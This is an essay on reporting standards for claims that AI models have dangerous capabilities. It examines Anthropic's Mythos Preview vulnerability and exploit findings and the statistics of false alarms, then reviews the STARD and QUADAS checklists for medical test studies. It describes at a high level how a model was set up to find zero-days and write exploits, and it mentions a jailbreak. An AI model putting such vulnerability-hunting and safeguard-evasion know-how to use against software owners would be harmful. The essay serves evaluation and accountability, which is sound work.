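# Reporting standards for claims that AI systems have dangerous capabilities

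## What a claim of dangerous capability says and what it leaves out

A claim of dangerous capability is a public statement, usually from the company that built an AI model, about how far the model could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or making a biological weapon. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies calls a skill dangerous once it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". A reporting standard would be an agreed list of the figures each claim must include: how many of the reported results were real, how many the model missed, how many attempts and how much computing the search took, and how much of the checking people did. Medicine has had such a list for diagnostic tests, called STARD, since 2003, but AI has only the beginnings of one.

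### The Mythos announcement

On 7 April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that it considered too dangerous to release to the public. The company said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets an attacker do something the software's owner did not intend. Through an arrangement called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, access to the model so that they could repair their products first.

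Anthropic's researchers published the technical account the same day, in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). It concentrated on zero-days, which are previously unknown vulnerabilities, and exploits, which are working attacks built on a vulnerability. The researchers described only a few cases, such as a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a video-processing library, because over 99% of the vulnerabilities they had found still had no fix and they thought it irresponsible to publish the details.

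The search was simple. The researchers put a program and its source code in an environment cut off from the internet and asked the model to find a vulnerability. Many copies of the model worked in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had ranked as most promising. Each copy read the code, looked for possible vulnerabilities, ran the program to test them, and then either wrote a report or stated that it had found nothing. Another copy judged whether each report was real and interesting. People then triaged the reports by reproducing, judging and ranking them. Outside contractors validated the most severe ones before Anthropic sent them to the maintainers responsible for the software, who decide whether a report describes a vulnerability and fix it if it does.

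Counts taken at successive stages of this process can differ a great deal. The "thousands" figure dates from before the contractors had reviewed most of the reports. They had reviewed 198, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of those and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if the model's ratings were as accurate for the remaining reports, there would be over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity.

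Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* made an early complaint that the claim of thousands of flaws rested on 198 manual reviews. The sample size is probably the lesser problem, since a random sample of 198 would estimate a rate of 89% to within four or five percentage points either way. But the contractors received the most severe reports, so the sample was not random. The 89% also measures agreement about severity, not how many reports described a flaw that did not exist.

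Critics wanted the false positive rate for the model's unfiltered output, without which nobody could tell whether the published examples were typical. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, and David Lie pointed out that the public had no idea how often Mythos flagged sound code. They added that researchers working with similar models had found that a model which detects nearly every real bug also reports plausible but nonexistent ones in code that has already been corrected. In Mashable's *Is Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing a PR stunt?* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, noted the lack of a false positive rate, a comparison with existing security tools and a statement of how much manual review the work had required. In remarks excerpted in AI Now Institute's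 *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she said that withholding the model even from independent evaluators "simply obscures experts' abilities to independently validate their claims".

Carlini and colleagues had a partial answer. Most of the bugs they described are memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. The tool AddressSanitizer halts a running program when this happens, so a report that triggers it almost certainly describes a real bug. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced 112 bug reports on the Firefox browser that passed this check, and all of them were real. The researchers had not yet found a false positive in the FFmpeg search.

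The evidence is strong for flaws that cause a crash, but it does not extend to other flaws, such as a faulty check of a user's permissions. A crash also does not show whether an attacker could exploit the bug, and the researchers themselves doubted that anyone could easily turn the FFmpeg flaw into a working exploit. Engineers at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, saw consistently more false positives from AI scanners in projects written in memory-unsafe languages such as C and C++, where AddressSanitizer is most useful. The good record on Firefox and FFmpeg may therefore be due more to the crash check than to the model's judgement. The security blogger Davi Ottenheimer noted that Anthropic later published an overall rate, with 90.6% of 1,752 checked findings real.

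### Four forms of claim

The Mythos announcement made several kinds of claim, which need different evidence. The "thousands" figure is a count of findings in real software. Carlini and colleagues stress a large advantage of such counts, which is that the model cannot have memorised a flaw from its training data if nobody knew of it before. The weakness is that nobody knows how many flaws were there to find, and the count's reliability depends on who confirmed the findings. A confirmed vulnerability usually gets a CVE record, an entry in a public catalogue that gives each disclosed vulnerability its own number, but few such records were available in April. In flyingpenguin's polemic *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, Ottenheimer reviewed the 244-page model report (also called a system card), the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks. He reported that it contained no list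 of CVE records, no false positive rate and no count of zero-days; the "thousands" figure came from the launch posts.

A benchmark score is a result on a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of grading. In Anthropic's exploit benchmark, models tried to turn vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, all since repaired, into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The UK government's AI Security Institute found a similar advance in its own tests, according to Mashable. Such comparisons clearly show that one model is better than another, but they don't show how many new flaws a model can find. Even Schneier and Lie confused the two when they described the 181 as attacks on vulnerabilities that Mythos had discovered. They were successful attempts to exploit flaws that Opus 4.6 had found.

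Biology relies more on trials with human participants, in which researchers compare people who get the model's help with people who do not. CSIS cites two. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, 153 participants worked in a laboratory, and help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed a multistage task. These results are compatible because the first trial tested writing a protocol and the second tested doing laboratory work. The odds ratio in the first trial is hard to interpret without the internet-only group's success rate. If that rate were 10%, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 34% succeeded with the model, and if it were 50%, about 82% did.

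The fourth form is the claim of absence, which says that a model lacks a dangerous capability or stays below some threshold of risk. The Mythos model report contained one: "Current risks remain low." Absence is harder to show than presence, because one confirmed exploit proves that a model can write exploits, while a hundred failures may mean only that the testers gave it poor tools or too little time. For instance, Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a memory flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, but could not build a functional exploit for it. That result covers only their own attempts, and someone with more patience or expertise might get the model to build one.

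People act on all four forms, often within days. Anthropic based its release decision on the Mythos results. That same week, Federal Reserve chairman Jerome Powell and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the heads of large banks to an emergency meeting about the model, according to a CNBC report cited by Mashable. In June the US government put export controls on two successor models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off access to them. According to Techdirt, the trigger was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. A jailbreak is alarming only if one already believes the developer's claims about what the model can do.

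People who run security departments have to decide what to spend money on, so a longer list of vulnerabilities is useful to them only if it shows which ones are real and urgent. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune (2026) that his field had never had trouble finding vulnerabilities and already had a pile of them that nobody fixes. A regulator deciding whether a model is safe to release has more to fear from tests that miss a dangerous ability than from tests that exaggerate one.

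### How a good detector produces mostly false alarms

Four quantities describe how well any detector works, whether it looks for tumours or software flaws. Suppose a model examines 10,000 functions, the small units from which programmers build a program, and 100 of them contain a flaw. The prevalence, which is the share of examined cases that have the condition, is 1%. If the model flags 90 of the 100 flawed functions, its recall, which is the share of real flaws it finds, is 90%; medical researchers call this sensitivity. If it correctly leaves 95% of the sound functions unflagged, its specificity is 95%.

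Both rates sound respectable. But there are 9,900 sound functions, and 5% of 9,900 is 495.

| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 alarms, 90 point to real flaws, about 15%. This share is called the precision, or in medicine the positive predictive value. Overall accuracy would hide how low it is. The model classified 9,495 of the 10,000 functions correctly, or 95%, while a tool that never flagged anything would have scored 99%.

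Precision depends on prevalence as well as on the detector. With recall *r*, specificity *s* and prevalence *p*, all written as fractions, precision is *rp* / (*rp* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*)). If the same model, with the same recall and specificity, moves to code where flaws are rarer, the true alarms dwindle and the false ones stay nearly constant:

| Flawed functions in 10,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
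|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10 | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

In the Mythos case, Carlini and colleagues chose heavily audited software because earlier reviewers had already removed nearly all the trivial bugs, which makes a discovery there more impressive. That choice also puts the search near the bottom of the table, where a detector needs very high specificity to be useful. To reach 90% precision in the 1% example, the model could raise only 10 false alarms among the 9,900 sound functions, a specificity of about 99.9%. A crash check can reach that specificity for memory flaws. For other kinds of flaw, a second model or people do the filtering, and readers need the figures from before and after the filter to judge how much of the work the first model did.

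A model can also have high precision but low recall. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, tested Mythos on one class of flaw. Its *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* reports a precision of 80.0% and a recall of 13.9%. The test set held 144 real flaws, so the percentages are consistent with 25 reports, of which 20 were right, and 124 missed flaws. The model would look excellent if only its precision were reported and nearly useless if only its recall were.

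How accurate a system appears can depend on which findings are counted. Mythos reported five vulnerabilities in curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, and the maintainers accepted one of them, according to Security Affairs' *The world's most "Dangerous" AI, Anthropic's Mythos, found only one flaw*. The same scan also listed about twenty ordinary bugs, with "barely any false positives", according to the maintainer's blog (daniel.haxx.se, 2026).

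Filling in the two-by-two table also requires knowing which functions are flawed. In practice, that depends on a reference standard, which is the procedure or judge that decides whether a result counts as correct. Examples include a crash under AddressSanitizer and a maintainer's decision.

### The report and the test behind it

Careful testing and full reporting don't always go together. Semgrep's comparison is closer to a weak test reported in full. Semgrep disclosed that a language model had judged the Mythos results while a fixed matching rule judged the other models', and that Mythos had been set up to look for many classes of flaw at once. These are defects in a comparison made by a company with a product to sell, but the disclosure lets readers allow for them. Anthropic's search looks like a careful test reported badly. Running the program to confirm each suspicion and paying outside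 experts to validate the worst findings are sound practice, but the announcement lacked the rates an outsider would need to judge the result.

A missing figure is weak evidence that the figure is bad. Khlaaf suspected that Anthropic had kept its language vague to attract investment. But the company had another reason to hold back, since details of unpatched flaws would help attackers, and it promised in its model report to release more data as the fixes went out. That reason justifies withholding where a flaw is and how it works, but it hardly justifies withholding totals, such as the number of reports that contractors rejected, which would not help an attacker. Schneier and Lie could therefore support the decision to withhold the model and, in the same essay, call for mandatory disclosure of aggregate performance figures.

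## What the STARD standard asks of studies of medical tests

A diagnostic accuracy study measures how well a medical test, such as a scan or a blood test, separates patients who have a disease from those who do not. Researchers give the test to a group of patients, use a reference standard such as a biopsy to establish who has the disease, and compare the results in the same two-by-two table used for a search for software flaws. Readers need to know much the same things in both cases: which cases the researchers examined and how they decided what was true.

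### The problem that led to STARD

For a long time, medical readers could rarely find this out. Reid and colleagues (1995), in *Use of Methodological Standards in Diagnostic-Test Research*, checked 112 studies published in four prominent general medical journals from 1978 to 1993 against seven accepted standards. In 27% of the studies, authors specified the range of patients tested. In 22%, they reported how often the test gave an indeterminate result and what they did about it, and in 11% they gave a measure of statistical uncertainty. Practice improved over the period, but even in 1990–1993 only one standard was met by more than half of the studies, namely that the test result should not influence who received the reference standard.

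These counts do not show whether the lapses affected the results. Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999) measured the effect in *Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, using 218 evaluations of tests from 184 studies. Only 15 of the evaluations met all eight of the researchers' criteria for a sound study.

Lijmer and colleagues measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines both kinds of error in one number. It is the odds of a positive result among patients with the disease, divided by the odds of a positive result among patients without it. For a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the odds are 80 to 20 in the first group and 10 to 90 in the second, which gives a ratio of 36. They then compared studies of the same test with and without a given shortcoming to get a relative diagnostic odds ratio. A value above one means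 that the test looked better in the studies with the shortcoming.

| Shortcoming | Relative diagnostic odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Patients known to be ill, compared with a separate control group | 3.0 | 2.0–4.5 |
| Different reference standards for positive and negative results | 2.2 | 1.5–3.3 |
| No criteria described for the test | 1.7 | 1.1–2.5 |
| No description of the patients | 1.4 | 1.1–1.7 |
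| Reference standard interpreted with knowledge of the test result | 1.3 | 1.0–1.9 |

Tripling an odds ratio of 36 gives 108, which could mean a sensitivity of about 87% and a specificity of about 94%. That would cut the reported false alarms by about two-fifths without any improvement in the test. The comparison was observational, so the weaker studies may have differed from the stronger ones in other ways. The interval for the last row also reaches 1.0, the value for no effect.

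Two rows of the table concern reporting. Authors who did not describe their patients or their criteria published higher accuracy than authors who did. Omitting a description cannot change the results, so the omissions probably accompany weaker designs. This is some evidence, at least from medicine, for treating a missing figure as a mild warning about the figures that do appear.

The first STARD statement followed in 2003, with 25 items and a flow diagram, and two dozen journals published it. It improved reporting only modestly, and in 2015 a group of 85 researchers, editors, journalists, funders and others replaced the list with a new one containing 30 items. Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015) explain in *STARD 2015* that each item on the new list had to help readers judge the potential for bias, whether the findings apply elsewhere, or whether the conclusions are valid.

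### Four biases

Spectrum bias arises when the patients in a study are not typical of the patients who will get the test. *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* (Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues, 2016), which explains the checklist item by item, cites results for exercise tests that look for coronary artery disease. The tests detected 39% of patients with one diseased vessel, 58% of those with two and 77% of those with three. A study that recruited only patients with three diseased vessels would therefore report a sensitivity of 77%, while one with equal numbers of each kind would report 58%. Healthy volunteers inflate specificity because they seldom have the other illnesses that can cause a false alarm. A software benchmark that mixed notorious bugs with simple, clean code would overstate a model's sensitivity and specificity for the same reasons.

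Partial verification means that only some patients receive the reference standard. It occurs in up to 26% of diagnostic studies, according to Cohen and colleagues, and is especially common when the reference standard is invasive. In one study of CT colonography, a scan of the bowel, 41 eligible patients with negative or only mildly positive scans never had the reference examination. Any growths the scan missed in these patients would not have been counted, so the researchers warned that their estimate of accuracy might be slightly too high.

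In differential verification, every patient gets a reference standard, but not the same one. Doctors might take a biopsy from patients with a positive scan and follow the others for a year. Suppose 100 patients have a tumour and the scan finds 80. If half of the 20 missed tumours grow too slowly to show up within the year, the researchers will count 80 detected out of 90, a sensitivity of 89% instead of 80%. Semgrep's comparison of AI models had a related defect, because it did not judge Mythos the same way as the other models.

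The last bias is review bias, which comes from unblinded reading, where the person who interprets one result already knows the other. If 20 of 200 patients have biopsies that could be read either way, a pathologist who knows the scan results and follows them whenever in doubt will agree with the scan in all 20 cases, while one who does not know them might agree in 10. That difference adds five percentage points to the scan's apparent accuracy. Similarly, the 89% agreement between Anthropic's contractors and Mythos on how severe the flaws were would mean less if the contractors had seen the model's rating before they chose their own.

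Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues (2004) reviewed the evidence on these biases in *Sources of variation and bias in studies of diagnostic accuracy* and found that the effects of disease severity and partial verification were among the best documented. They found limited evidence on differential verification, and almost none on the arbitrary choice of a threshold or on patients who drop out. Some STARD items therefore rest on measured effects and others mainly on statistical reasoning.

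### The 30 items

The checklist follows the order of a scientific article. The table below groups the items by function instead.

| Items | What authors report | What a reader can then detect |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | That this is an accuracy study; a structured abstract | Headline claims without the methods behind them |
| 3, 4 | Intended use and role of the test; hypotheses | Accuracy measured for the wrong purpose; aims rewritten to suit the results |
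| 5–9 | Whether they planned data collection in advance; who was eligible; how, where and when they found patients; whether they took everyone, a random sample or whoever was convenient | Spectrum bias |
| 10, 11 | The test and the reference standard in enough detail to repeat both; why they chose that standard | A weak reference standard; differential verification |
| 12 | Cut-offs, and whether they fixed them in advance | A threshold picked to flatter the test |
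| 13 | What the readers of each result knew about the other | Review bias |
| 14, 17, 18 | Statistical methods; subgroup analyses; planned sample size | Chance results that look like discoveries |
| 15, 16 | How they handled indeterminate and missing results | Awkward cases dropped from the count |
| 19 | A diagram of the flow of patients | Partial verification |
| 20, 21 | Patients' characteristics; severity of disease; other diagnoses | Spectrum bias |
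| 22 | Time and treatment between test and reference standard | Disease that changed in the meantime |
| 23, 24 | The cross-tabulation; accuracy with confidence intervals | Arithmetic mistakes; a hidden weak rate; small samples |
| 25 | Harm from the testing | Dangers that accuracy figures leave out |
| 26, 27 | Limitations; implications for practice | Conclusions stronger than the data |
| 28–30 | Registration; full protocol; funding | Selective publication; changes of plan; a sponsor's influence |

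Intended use comes early in the list because it determines which errors matter. A test that doctors use to rule a disease out needs very high sensitivity, since they will send home everyone who tests negative. A test that confirms a disease before surgery needs very high specificity. STARD also asks for hypotheses, because authors who never say how accurate the test had to be can describe almost any result as promising. Cohen and colleagues cite a survey of 126 reports from high-impact journals in which 88% stated no clear hypothesis.

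A cut-off turns a measurement into a yes or no. Researchers who try many cut-offs and report the best one will usually publish an accuracy figure that later studies cannot match, especially when the sample is small. One study of a stool test avoided this problem by using a cut-off of 50 nanograms per millilitre, which the Dutch screening programme was then expecting to adopt.

STARD asks researchers to report how many test results were indeterminate and how they handled them. They may exclude these results, count them as errors or treat them as a separate category. For some tests, up to 40% of results can be indeterminate. If researchers exclude them, the test may look very accurate on the remaining patients but be of little use in a clinic.

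The cross-tabulation is the two-by-two table itself, in whole numbers. Cohen and colleagues reproduce one from a study of whether pain on driving over speed bumps is a sign of appendicitis:

| | Appendicitis | No appendicitis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain over speed bumps | 33 | 21 | 54 |
| No pain | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 34 | 30 | 64 |

A newspaper could report only the sensitivity, which is 33 out of 34, or 97%. But the specificity is 9 out of 30, or 30%, because most patients without appendicitis also felt the pain. With only 30 such patients, the 95% confidence interval for the specificity runs from about 17% to 48%. Samples this small are not unusual. The median study in a survey of eight leading journals had 118 participants, and sensitivity is calculated only from those who have the disease.

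The 2015 version of STARD added items on registration, the protocol and funding. When researchers register a study before it begins, others can find out that it exists even if the results disappoint and nobody publishes them. Of 351 test accuracy studies in high-impact journals in 2012, only 15% were registered. The protocol lets readers compare the plan with the article. Researchers also name their funders and describe the funders' role, because company sponsorship tends to go with results that favour the company.

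STARD also has a separate short list, called STARD for Abstracts. Doctors sometimes make decisions based on an abstract because they cannot get the full article or have no time to read it, and surveys had found that abstracts often lacked key facts about methods and results. Like an abstract, an AI company's launch post is the text most people read.

### Following patients through a study

The flow diagram shows what happened to everyone who could have taken part. In the following invented study, doctors evaluate a new scan for a disease that only a biopsy can confirm.

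| Stage | Patients | Who dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 1,000 | |
| Had the scan | 960 | 40 declined |
| Had a clear result | 920 (200 positive, 720 negative) | 40 had indeterminate scans |
| Had the biopsy | 380 (200 positive, 180 negative) | 540 with negative scans |

The biopsies find the disease in 120 of the 200 patients with positive scans and in 9 of the 180 with negative scans. If the authors use only the 380 patients who had both procedures, the scan detects 120 of 129 cases, a sensitivity of 93%, and correctly clears 171 of 251 healthy patients, a specificity of 68%.

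Both figures are wrong for the full group of 920 patients. Of the 180 negative scans that someone checked, 5% were mistaken. If those 180 patients were a random sample of the 720 with negative scans, about 36 of the 720 have the disease and 684 do not. In that case, the scan detected 120 of 156 cases, a sensitivity of 77%, and cleared 684 of 764 healthy patients, a specificity of 90%. A report that gave only the 93% sensitivity would leave out most of the missed cases, and readers could not detect the omission without the diagram.

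The correction depends on how the doctors chose the 180 patients to biopsy. If they chose patients with worrying symptoms, 5% is too high an estimate for the remaining 540, and the true sensitivity is above 77%. If 10 of the 40 patients with indeterminate scans have the disease, counting every indeterminate scan as an error lowers the corrected sensitivity to 72% and the specificity to 86%.

The diagnostic odds ratio would not have revealed the problem, because it is 28.5 for both the 380 patients and the corrected figures. Checking fewer negative scans raised the sensitivity and lowered the specificity by amounts that cancel out in the ratio. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a guide to these biases, lists this as a limitation of the relative diagnostic odds ratio and a possible reason why Lijmer and colleagues found no significant effect for some forms of bias. Their table therefore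 doesn't reliably show how much harm partial verification does.

### Judging the study as well as the report

Authors can comply with every STARD item and still have done a poor study. They satisfy item 9 if they say that they enrolled whichever patients were convenient, and item 13 if they say that the pathologist knew the scan results. Cohen and colleagues explicitly say that item 13 does not address whether blinding is desirable. The EQUATOR Network, which maintains a library of reporting guidelines, warns on its STARD page against using the checklist to appraise a study's quality and refers readers to other tools, including QUADAS.

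QUADAS is for people who write systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies, and who must decide how far to trust each one. It dates from the same year as STARD. The revised version, which Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues (2011) describe in *QUADAS-2*, covers four areas: patient selection, the test, the reference standard, and flow and timing. Reviewers judge the risk of bias in each area. For the first three they also judge applicability, meaning how well the study fits the review's question. Answers to the QUADAS-2 questions can count against a study. For example, STARD has authors state how they sampled patients, while a QUADAS-2 reviewer asks whether the sample was consecutive or random, and "no" is the worse answer. Reviewers also ask whether the researchers avoided comparing known cases with separate controls, the design with the largest inflation in Lijmer and colleagues'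 table.

The current version, QUADAS-3, appeared in February 2026. Reviewers now begin by describing an ideal trial for their question, and draw a flow diagram for each study. According to the University of Bristol, which hosts the tool, they also judge each estimate separately instead of giving the study a single verdict. That would suit AI announcements, which often mix strong and weak figures. Reviewers would judge Anthropic's crash-checked Firefox reports more favourably than its extrapolation to thousands of severe flaws.

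QUADAS still depends on what researchers disclose. If they don't report how they chose their patients, a reviewer can't judge whether they chose them well. A field that had only a checklist like STARD would get more open reports, but nobody would be required to judge which ones to believe.

### When no perfect reference standard exists

Sensitivity and specificity measure a test's accuracy only if the reference standard is right. For cases where it is wrong, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews new diagnostic tests before companies can market them, gave non-binding advice in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007).

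If a good reference standard exists but is impractical to use on everyone, the FDA recommends applying it to a well-chosen subset. One option is to check every patient on whom the new test and an older method disagree, plus a random sample of those on whom they agree, and then adjust the rates to account for the patients left out. If no standard exists, a panel of experts may be able to construct one. The panel should do this without reference to the new test's results, and preferably before anyone collects a specimen. If that is impossible, the company should report only how often its test agrees with the existing method. It should call these figures positive and negative percent agreement, not sensitivity and specificity, because two tests can agree and both be wrong.

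A worked example in the guidance shows how easily agreement between tests can mislead. A new test and an older, imperfect method give the same result for 211 of 220 patients, an agreement of 95.9%. The company then checks the nine disputed results against a reference standard, which confirms the new test's result in eight. If the company corrects those eight entries in the table, agreement rises to 99.5%, and the new test appears to have detected the disease in 45 of the 46 patients who had it, or 98%. But the reference standard, applied to all 220 patients, shows that 51 had the disease and the new test detected it in 44 of them, or 86%. Both methods had missed the same six patients, who were not rechecked because the two results agreed.

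The FDA calls this practice discrepant resolution and advises against it. Rechecking only the disagreements can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse, so the test's apparent performance cannot fall. Even settling the disagreements by coin toss would raise it. An AI company would make the same mistake if it sought a second opinion only on the vulnerability reports that a maintainer had rejected, then added those the second reviewer accepted to its count of real vulnerabilities.

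### What STARD-AI adds

Medical AI raises problems that the 2015 list does not cover. For a program that reads scans, the scans it learned from may be too similar to those in the study, and the developer can change the program with a software update. After consulting more than 240 people, Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published a version for studies of medical AI in September 2025, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. It has 18 new or modified items.

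The STARD-AI checklist has 40 numbered items, and many of the additions concern data. Authors should state where the data came from, who labelled them and how experienced the labellers were. They should describe how they developed the program and give the software version and the sample sizes for training, validation and testing. If they tested the program on an independent dataset, they should explain how it differs from the training data. The prevalence problem applies here too, so they should also say whether the disease is distributed in their data as it would be among the patients the program is meant for.

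Under other items, authors state who is meant to use the program and how much expertise the user needs. They also report any analysis of its errors and of its fairness to different groups, declare commercial interests, and state whether outsiders can obtain the data and code. One item covers whether the program's outputs are stored for later audit, which is useful for any claim whose details cannot be published immediately.

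Most of this would apply to a language model that looks for software flaws, but none of the 40 items covers how many attempts the program made or how much computing it used. That omission hardly matters for a program that reads each scan once, but a system that runs many copies of a model in parallel, as Anthropic's did with Mythos, can find more flaws simply because someone paid for a longer search.

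## Whether STARD improved reporting

Soon after the first STARD list appeared in 2003, researchers began to measure adherence, the share of the list's items that a published article reports. *Adherence to STARD* (Korevaar, van Enst and colleagues, 2014) pooled 16 of these evaluations, which covered 1,496 articles. In the 13 evaluations that used all 25 items, the average number of items reported ranged from 9.1 to 14.3, with a median of 12.8, about half the list.

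### The size of the gain

Six of the evaluations gave separate scores for articles from before and after STARD. Korevaar and colleagues combined these scores and estimated that the later articles reported 1.41 more items (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 2.18). That estimate covers only the first years after STARD. Of the 383 later articles, 349 came out in 2004 and 2005, and many must have reported studies designed before STARD existed.

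One of the six evaluations, by Wilczynski, found no significant change. It compared 240 articles from twelve journals, published in either 2001–2002 or 2004–2005, on 13 of the 25 items. Smidt and colleagues also sampled twelve journals but scored all 25 items, and the average number reported rose from 11.9 in 2000 to 13.6 in 2004. Pooling just these two evaluations gives a gain of 1.02 items, with an interval from −0.08 to 2.12. Both results are consistent with a gain of about one item, so they disagree less than they seem to.

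Korevaar and colleagues later scored 112 articles from 2012 in the twelve widely cited journals that Smidt had used.

| Year | Articles | Mean items reported, of 25 | Articles with more than half the items | Articles with more than 20 items | Articles with a flow diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 124 | 11.9 | 41% | 0% | 2% |
| 2004 | 141 | 13.6 | 62% | 2% | 12% |
| 2012 | 112 | 15.3 | 74% | 10% | 36% |

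The gain over twelve years was 3.4 items. Between 2004 and 2012 it came mainly from articles that were already fairly complete, and the worst-reported quarter hardly improved. Reporting of some items got worse. For example, 77% of articles explained how the researchers had sampled their patients in 2004, but only 55% did in 2012. By 2012, eleven of the twelve journals recommended or required STARD, but only 7 of the 112 articles mentioned it.

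The newest figures are for the 30-item list of 2015. Across 14 reviews covering 1,115 studies, mean adherence was 53.2%, or about 16 items (confidence interval 45.9% to 60.5%), with no detectable trend over time. Adherence was highest in imaging studies, at 61.7%, compared with 48.5% for laboratory tests and 39.4% for other fields. The overall figure is close to the 51% that Korevaar and colleagues found for the older list, but the new list is longer and includes items that authors seldom report, such as a registration number, so a similar percentage means somewhat more information was reported.

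Scores from different reviewers are also hard to compare. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* covers 74 studies of bedside ultrasound, which reported a mean of 19.7 of 30 items (66%). *Transparency and completeness of reporting of depression screening tool accuracy studies* covers 106 studies, which reported a mean of 11.5 of 34 items and sub-items (34%). But its reviewers separately classed another 8.6 items per study as "partially reported". Giving half a point for each of those would raise the depression studies' score to about 46% and remove over a third of the gap.

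### When *Radiology* made the checklist mandatory

The journal *Radiology* had endorsed STARD from the start, and in February 2016 it began to require a completed checklist with every research manuscript. Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2023), in *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory to use*, compared 39 accuracy studies the journal published in 2015 with 27 from 2019. They left out one item they could not judge reliably, so the maximum score was 29. The median score rose from 18.0 to 19.5, and the mean rose by 2.2 items (interval 1.2 to 3.3).

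| What authors reported | 2015, recommended | 2019, mandatory |
|---|---|---|
| Flow diagram | 38% | 96% |
| How they selected patients | 56% | 93% |
| Patients' characteristics | 62% | 93% |
| Objectives and hypotheses | 31% | 59% |
| Registration number | 3% | 19% |
| Time between test and reference standard | 56% | 44% |
| Handling of missing data | 31% | 22% |
| Cut-offs for the reference standard | 38% | 30% |
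| Methods for estimating accuracy | 67% | 59% |
| Handling of indeterminate results | 28% | 22% |

The first three rows account for more than half of the average gain, and the flow diagram alone accounts for about a quarter. Reporting got worse for the items in the last five rows. With so few articles, any one of these declines could be due to chance. Even the largest, in reporting the time between the two tests, was from 22 of 39 articles to 12 of 27. Still, the requirement evidently did not improve the reporting of these items, which include some of the most important for detecting bias, such as the handling of indeterminate results.

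### Why the gain may not be due to STARD

All of these studies compare articles from before a change with articles from after it, which can show that reporting improved but not what would have happened without STARD. Reporting was already getting better before the list existed, as Reid and colleagues found for articles from 1978 to 1993. Journals may also have hired more statistical reviewers or allowed longer online supplements in the same years. The scorers might also have contributed to the measured improvement, because neither Stahl's reviewers nor Korevaar's were blind to publication date, and anyone who expects improvement may score a later article more generously.

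One way to deal with an existing trend is an interrupted time series, in which researchers estimate the trend before the change and test whether it shifts afterwards. A simple version is

score = *a* + *b*₁*t* + *b*₂*D* + *b*₃*Ds*

where *t* is the year, *D* is 0 before STARD and 1 after it, and *s* is the number of years since. The coefficient *b*₁ is the old trend, *b*₂ is any sudden jump, and *b*₃ is the change in the yearly rate of improvement. If reporting was improving steadily anyway, a before-and-after comparison would show a gain, but *b*₂ and *b*₃ would both be near zero.

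Yellur and Hassan (2017), in *Impact of STARD on reporting quality of diagnostic accuracy studies in a*, applied this method to 76 articles in the *Indian Journal of Medical Research*. Their simple comparison showed no overall change, but the time series showed a significant improvement in the trend. The improvement became significant only from 2010, seven years after STARD, and each yearly average is based on only about four articles, since the 76 span nearly two decades. As Yellur and Hassan acknowledge, the method also can't separate STARD's effect from that of anything else that changed at the same time.

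Cardiac imaging offers somewhat better evidence that STARD improved reporting. *Quality of reporting in cardiac MRI, CT and SPECT diagnostic accuracy studies* found no trend in adherence before 2003, after adjusting for the journals' impact factors, and a rise of about 1.5 percentage points a year since then, as one would expect if STARD had an effect. But adherence rose only for MRI, from 65% to 74%, and CT, from 62% to 79%. For SPECT, a scan that uses a radioactive tracer, it stayed at about 72%. A journal's impact factor also predicted good reporting better than whether its instructions mentioned STARD.

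That last result is a reason to distrust comparisons between journals that adopted STARD and journals that did not. Health Imaging's *High marks* describes higher scores for adopting journals in studies of CT scans of the coronary arteries. But the journals that adopted STARD early may simply have had more careful editors.

Comparing the change in two similar journals is more informative. Stahl's group had also scored *European Radiology*, which began to encourage STARD in mid-2017 but did not require it. Its mean score rose from 15.1 items in 2015 to 16.3 in 2019, on the same 29-item scale. If *Radiology* would have gained the same 1.2 items through encouragement and the general trend, then making the checklist mandatory accounts for about one of the 2.2 items it gained. The samples are small enough that the true effect could be zero. The flow diagram is probably the best candidate for a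 real effect of the requirement, since its use rose by 58 percentage points in *Radiology* and 29 in *European Radiology*.

### A randomised trial of a mandatory checklist

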